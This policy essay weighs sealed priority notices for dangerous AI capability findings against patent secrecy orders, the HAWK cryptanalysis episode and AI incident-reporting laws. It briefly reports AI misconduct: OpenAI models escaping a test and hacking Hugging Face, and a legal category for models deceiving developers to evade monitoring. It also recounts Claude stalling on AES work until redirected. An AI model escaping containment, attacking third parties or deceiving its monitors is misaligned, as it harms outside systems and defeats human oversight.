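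The later figures show more activity but don't show whether Anthropic now meets its deadlines. On 2 November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records, which are entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws, for bugs in its ledger, but it listed fewer than 100 of them. The rest belonged to findings whose disclosure window was still open, or were waiting for the catalogue's administrators to publish them. Anthropic did not say how many findings were past their deadline or how many had extensions. Publishing the first number would be useful because readers could then compare everyone who reported by the same rules.

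Anthropic sets its own deadlines and extensions, and it holds the only copy of most of the documents, apart from those it has sent to maintainers and security firms. It has published many findings anyway, probably because its reputation depends on doing so. But this arrangement would be weaker for a test score, because no maintainer would be waiting for a report and nobody outside the company would know that a deadline had passed.

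### American secrecy orders

Secrecy orders show what can happen when secrecy continues by default. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the Patent Office screens applications for subjects that might affect national security and sends those applications to the relevant agency. If the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and does not grant a patent. Anyone who breaks the order risks a fine or prison. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret. The most recent public list, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

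Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a secrecy order lasts one year in peacetime unless the government renews it. An inventor can ask for the order to end and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But inventors may not know why the agency objected, so they have little basis for a challenge. They can also claim compensation, a right that a 1980 congressional report called "more illusory than real".

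The yearly review rarely ends in release. These are the official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024, evidently updated since) gives a total of 6,543 orders for 2025, with 102 new and 30 lifted. These figures are consistent with the official total for 2024, but the paper is a less reliable source than the official count.

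The government lifted 81 orders over the five years in the table, an average of about 0.27% of those in force each year. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to lift half of them. It is hard to believe that serious reviewers would conclude every year that more than 99% of the secrets still needed protection, though some of the inventions may still be dangerous and outsiders can't check.

Few owners have much reason to object, because most orders cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Private inventors received only about 15 orders a year on average over this period, and none in 2024. This weakness would be worse with sealed notices, whose owners would have even less reason to object because they would have asked for the secrecy themselves.

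### What wartime secrecy cost

Secrecy orders were far more common in the Second World War, when they covered about one patent application in 25. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to the companies that received them. The Patent Office lifted most of the roughly 11,200 orders at once when the war ended, which makes it possible to compare inventions before, during and after secrecy.

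Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting. The effect was strongest among companies outside the government's research programme, which could not expect the government to become a customer. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had long been secret, and Gross concludes that a generation of further inventions was missing. His study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy also kept products off the market.

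The policy did keep inventions secret. Gross searched for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and found that these terms rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war.

Sealing a dangerous AI finding is partly meant to prevent further work, so that criminals can't improve A's attack. But it also keeps the finding from people who might have used it to build a defence. The comparison is imperfect, too, because the wartime companies had no choice, whereas A would choose to seal its finding and could go on using it.

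Wartime secrecy tended to last, partly because any one of four agencies could start an order by recommending it, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it, a process that took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave orders alone. In one agency's records of 4,837 orders, Gross found only 311 noted as lifted.

Two exceptions suggest that the procedure mattered. In 1944 the War Production Board reviewed the roughly 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy, and by September 1945 nearly all of them had been released. At the end of August 1945, officials reversed the general rule, so that every order would end on 30 November unless an agency specifically asked to keep it. Fewer than 800 survived to the end of the year, most of them about nuclear energy. Agencies had asked to keep fewer than one in ten,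 although the end of the war was obviously the main reason for releasing so many.

### Whether renewal should be cheap

Unlimited renewal would let holders keep a finding sealed for as long as it remains dangerous. Defenders may need years to replace a currency's cryptography, for example, and a fixed final deadline would force the holder of an attack on it to publish too early or give up the credit. Low renewal fees would also protect independent researchers. If renewal cost $10,000 a year, a large AI company could easily pay, but someone as short of money as Meucci was would lose the claim.

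If renewal is cheap, a company can keep every result sealed and decide later which ones to claim. Rivals would unknowingly repeat the work, then lose credit for it when the company opened its notice. The archive would also keep growing, so comparing new notices with old ones would take more work and a break-in would expose more findings.

The risk of rediscovery makes secrecy harder to justify each year. When a flaw is new, its finder may well be the only person who knows about it. At the 2017 rates, the chance that someone else has found it after three years is between one in six and one in two, and AI tools have probably raised those odds. If that person is a criminal, continued secrecy helps them, because nobody has warned the people who could defend themselves.

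Renewal should therefore cost little money but require a good reason, and someone other than the holder should judge that reason. A company renewing a notice about a general attack method could argue that defenders need years to replace their systems. It could not argue this for a flaw that already has a fix, once people had had time to install it. A match should bring the next review forward but not open the notice automatically, since two careful companies may know about an attack that criminals don't.

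Under this rule, A could reasonably renew the secrecy of its attack tools but not of its score, since an attacker would learn little from the score beyond what B had already announced. The reviewer should ideally come from the people who defend industrial networks, because they would gain from an early warning and suffer from a careless release. The cautious officials of 1945, by contrast, lost nothing by saying no.

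## Where first-to-invent priority does not fit safety knowledge

A register with sensible fees, examiners and expiry dates could still be wrong to reward being first. The first-to-invent rule determined who should own an invention. The main use of a dangerous capability finding is to warn people, and a second warning can be as useful as the first.

### The argument for notices

The argument for sealed priority notices has four premises:

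1. Developers want credit for their dangerous findings.
2. At present they can get it only by publishing the details.
3. A sealed notice would give them the credit without publication.
4. Developers who can get credit this way will publish fewer dangerous details.

Researchers want credit, as Joliot's team probably did in 1939, but companies have more mixed motives. When a company announces that its model can break into networks, it gets attention from customers, investors and governments, and it may value that attention more than being recognised as first. A sealed notice attracts no attention, so it would be a poor substitute for an announcement.

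Developers can sometimes get credit without publishing the details. Google got credit for quantum circuits that it kept secret, and Anthropic got credit for Mythos Preview's hacking ability while withholding most of the flaws the model had found. But both companies were well known, and people took their announcements seriously. An unknown researcher who claimed to have broken Bitcoin's encryption and withheld the method would probably get no credit. The premise that credit requires publishing the details therefore applies most to people outside the large companies.

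A sealed notice would earn credit only if other people agreed to give it. Patent courts counted deliberate concealment against an inventor, and scientists mostly credit whoever publishes. Cryptographers may soon ask for more evidence than they do now, and a notice containing only a hash would not meet the standard some of them propose. In July 2026 Anthropic posted an AI-generated attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to a public mailing list on encryption standards. According to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), participants argued that such claims should come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on smaller targets, and one warned that the field would otherwise receive more claims than people could ever agree on.

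Even if notices earned credit and developers published fewer details, the public might be worse off. Suppose developers make 100 dangerous findings in a year. Without a register, they publish 10 in full, announce or report 50 without the details, and keep 40 to themselves. With a register, they seal 6 of the 10 they would have published. They also seal 15 of the 50 they would have announced or reported, and say nothing more about them, because filing takes less effort than warning people.

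The number of published attack methods falls from 10 to 4, as the argument predicts. But the number of findings that somebody outside the company has heard about falls from 60 to 39. If *h* is the average harm from publishing one attack method and *w* is the average harm from losing one warning, the register does good only if

6*h* > 21*w*.

Publishing a method would have to do more than 3.5 times as much harm as losing a warning.

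These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. The 6 may be too high, since the promise of a certified date seems to have persuaded hardly any physicists to withhold their papers in 1940. The argument depends most on the 15 findings that developers would have warned people about if they couldn't seal them. If the register accepted notices only from developers that had already told the people at risk, no warnings would be lost and the right-hand side would fall to zero.

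### How the warning about HAWK worked

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers hoped it would become a US standard that could resist quantum computers. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the third round of its competition, as one of nine candidates. HAWK's security depended on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The designers disguised the grid by transforming it, and an attacker had to work out the transformation.

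Van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* (2025) that anyone who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry in the grid could recover the key much faster, but they did not have one that worked against HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert on lattices.

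For HAWK-512, one of the two versions intended for use, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far beyond any computer. Anthropic also released code that could recover a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version meant as a target for code-breakers. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering a key takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server.

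Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. The designers had decided that the simple repairs, such as doubling the size of its parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. They could act so quickly after publication because they had already had weeks to check the mathematics privately.

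If Anthropic had instead filed a hash in June and told nobody, it would have had an equally good priority date. But the designers would have had nothing to check, and NIST's reviewers would have kept evaluating a scheme that Anthropic knew to be weak.

It is hard to tell how long this would have lasted. Another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to develop a different attack on HAWK, described in a draft dated 17 July. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached results similar to the model's later in the week of Anthropic's announcement. The delay might therefore have been only a few weeks. But the GPT-5.6 attack was weaker and might not have persuaded the designers to give up, and the person who succeeded later that week may have learned something from Anthropic's paper. If so, HAWK could have stayed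 in the competition for much longer.

Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so the delay would have done little damage and secrecy would have protected nobody. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that is already in use. A sealed notice would be more tempting in that case, but the cipher's users would also have more to lose from secrecy.

Anthropic did not need a sealed notice to prove its priority either, because HAWK's designers could confirm that they had received the attack in June. A developer that warns somebody also gains a witness to the date, so a notice is most useful when there is nobody suitable to tell. The researcher who used GPT-5.6 could have benefited more from one, since a date typed on a draft proves very little.

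Secrecy at an earlier stage could have done more harm. Mythos Preview began by extensively reviewing published research, and van Gent and Pulles had already worked out how an attack could proceed. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. If van Gent and Pulles had sealed their paper as a dangerous step towards an attack, the final step might have come only after HAWK had become a standard.

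### What a second finder adds

Under first to invent, the second inventor usually got nothing, but the second person to work on a dangerous finding may show whether the first person was right.

HAWK is another example. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues claimed in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026) that their method could recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time. This attack would have been much more serious than Anthropic's, because the work required would have grown too slowly with key size for longer keys to offer much protection. The claim depended on four unproved assumptions about numbers. In early July, Saarinen rejected it in *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time* (2026) and released the code and data so that others could check.

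A sealed notice would have given Nelson and colleagues a reliable date for their claim, but Saarinen could not have tested the claim while it was sealed. Saarinen's work also had no obvious place in a priority register, since showing that an attack fails is not the same as discovering it.

Checking a finding can take longer than making it, but a priority rule would reward only the finding. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attack remains impractical. The model took about a week to develop the improvement, while two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

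A second finding also shows how far a capability has spread. Qtonic Quantum points out that people can easily dismiss one company's result as advertising for its own model. The GPT-5.6 attack was harder to dismiss because it came from an unrelated researcher using a competitor's model. If Developer B's June result received no credit because Developer A was first, B would have less reason to report it, and defenders might keep thinking that only one company had the capability.

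### Each score belongs to one model

Camp and Minard could argue over who invented the kettle machine because both had made substantially the same machine. But companies A and B have tested different models, and neither test shows what the other company's model can do.

Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, in July 2026. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes. In a harder group, they broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes. Under a first-to-invent rule, the developer whose model ran first would get the credit and the other four scores would count as rediscoveries. That would make no sense, because somebody deciding whether to release one of those models needs the score for that model.

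A could answer that it was first to discover something more general, that an AI model can take over an industrial network. Someone can be first to discover that, but B could not learn from it whether B's own model was dangerous or its safeguards worked. A priority rule would give A credit for the general discovery, although the decision about each model depends on that model's score.

### Nobody to exclude

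A patent was a bargain in which the inventor described the invention to the public and got a temporary right to stop others from using it. With a sealed notice, the public gets no description, and A gets no right to stop B from building a similar model. Google could not stop Schrottenloher from publishing circuits that matched its own. A criminal would ignore such a right even if A had one.

Giving A an exclusive right would not be sensible either. B ought to test its own model for the same danger before releasing it, and a rule that prevented this would make everyone less safe. A can gain only a better reputation from being first.

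Even that reward could encourage the wrong kind of work. Anthropic published the instructions its researcher gave Claude during the work on AES. At first Claude refused to continue because it considered the task impossible. When it later proposed switching to an easier cipher, the researcher told it to keep the same target because they needed to find something worth publishing. The search was useful, since cryptographers attack weakened ciphers to learn how much safety margin the full versions have. But the exchange shows how the hope of credit can direct a search towards harder and more impressive attacks.

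Software companies use bug bounties to pay people who find security flaws. They pay after receiving a report, which gives them a chance to fix the flaw. A sealed notice would reward the finder without giving anyone that chance. This incentive to search would be most harmful for findings that have no fix, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily, because a race to be first would mainly increase the number of people who know how to do it.

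A developer might reply that companies will look for fewer dangers if they get no credit for finding them. This worry is reasonable for independent researchers but weaker for the largest companies, because California already requires them to explain how they assess their models for catastrophic risks and to follow their own procedures.

### Reporting laws

Reporting laws avoid the priority problem because the duty to report does not depend on who was first. An organization must report its own incident even if another reported a similar one the day before.

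California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of incident:

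- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous behaviour by a model.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
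- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A's test was none of these, because its model attacked a simulated network on A's instructions and nobody was hurt. A might still have to mention the result in a summary of its risk assessments. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. So the Office might learn of A's March result before B's test in June, but only if A included it in such an assessment.

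California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that prompt reports would help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but most of the law's definition of a reportable incident applies only after someone has been harmed. The gap became obvious in 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not apply. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that the company then asked the state to strengthen it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill he had vetoed two years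 earlier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It defines incidents in much the same way but allows only 72 hours to report them, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. Illinois has also passed a law on reporting incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

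In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents are deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. Developers that have signed it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

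The code comes closer than the American laws to covering A's finding. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report, including safety test results, on each of their most capable models when they put the model on the European market. A would have to include its March test if the result was relevant to the model's risks. But A would not have this duty if it kept the model for its own use outside Europe.

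| | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests, though the state may share reports with other authorities |
| New York, from 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | The office may share reports with other agencies, and its public summaries must be anonymous |
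| European Union | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or two to 15 days for a first report under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

### Sharing between companies

A government office that receives a report still has to pass the warning on to the people who need it. Companies can also warn one another directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, and says Anthropic was testing such a process with other companies. The idea comes from coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

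In a broader arrangement, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them, and worrying new abilities. The scheme is voluntary, and its public description gives no deadline for sharing a finding. The companies keep the information among themselves, so the operators of an industrial network would not learn of a finding unless someone told them separately.

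If A told B about its result in March, B could test its own model sooner and strengthen the safeguards before release. A priority rule would discourage A from sharing the result, because doing so would help B compete with A for priority. A could reduce that problem by keeping a dated copy of its message to show that it had warned B first.

The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities went further than any of these schemes, because its government coordinator would have warned defenders before anyone suffered harm. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. The states have since adopted confidential reporting, but mainly of incidents.

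California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress adopted the 2024 proposal with suitable rules on incidents, a developer might be able to meet California's requirements through the same system that warned defenders about capabilities.

### What a developer knew, and when

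Someone who accepts all these objections to priority can still defend sealed notices as evidence of what a developer knew and when. Each notice would be equally useful as evidence about the conduct of the developer that filed it, so for this purpose it doesn't matter that A and B tested different models or that A can't exclude B.

Suppose A files its notice on 1 March and releases the model in April with weak safeguards. On 22 April, it learns that the model has attacked a power network without human supervision and caused more than $1 billion in damage. California would require A to report the incident by 7 May. A might tell investigators that it could not have foreseen the attack, but its notice would show that the model had succeeded in 14 of 20 trials seven weeks earlier.

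A notice could also help enforce honesty rules. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If A had told the public in April that its model could not carry out serious cyberattacks, it would be hard to call that statement reasonable once the March notice was opened.

Another part of SB 53 already resembles a sealed notice. A developer may remove sensitive material from the safety documents it must publish, but it has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The rule does not require the developer to prove that the version it later produces is the original. The developer could prove this by publishing a hash of the full document alongside the redacted one, which would cost almost nothing and would not require a new register.

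Sealing an entire test log every week would cause trouble in a priority system, but here it would help an investigator, because a company that chose which results to seal could leave out the alarming ones. Even unread logs would matter, since a court considering negligence can ask what A should have noticed. New York's reporting rule similarly depends on when a developer learned enough to have a reasonable belief.

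A notice would still not show how long A had known before it filed. Unless the law required regular filing, the lack of a notice would prove nothing.

### Whether lawyers would let a company file

A company that wanted to avoid blame would have good reason not to create this evidence. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, which might include the one behind a sealed notice, and it could learn from the public list of hashes that there was something to ask for. If A destroyed the document or the nonce when it expected to be sued, a court could penalise A.

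Fines under the reporting laws are a small part of this risk. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. Penalties under New York's RAISE Act rise to $3 million for later violations. The act creates no private right to sue, but someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the damages could be much larger than the fines.

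New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made one concession to developers worried about liability. In her signing statement, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unrelated party could explain the limits of its knowledge. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret this as an attempt to reduce the liability of those who report. The concession helps a developer that knew little about the danger, but a sealed notice would be evidence that the developer knew a lot.

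A careful company might file anyway. If A found the danger on 1 March, warned defenders that week and delayed the release, the notice would help it show that it had behaved responsibly. But when A decides whether to file, its lawyers don't yet know what its managers will do about the finding. The companies most confident that they will act on bad results are the most likely to file, and they are the ones against which an investigator would least need evidence.

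Lawmakers could make filing safer by keeping sealed notices out of evidence in court, as a 2022 federal law does for the reports companies must submit to the government about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But then nobody could use the notices to prove in court what a developer knew.

American aviation uses a compromise in which pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes their names and returns a dated slip as proof that they filed. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

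A similar rule for AI developers could limit penalties for a company that filed promptly and acted on its findings. Company A would keep this protection if it had warned the operators of industrial networks within 15 days, but lose it if it had ignored its result and released the model without safeguards in April.
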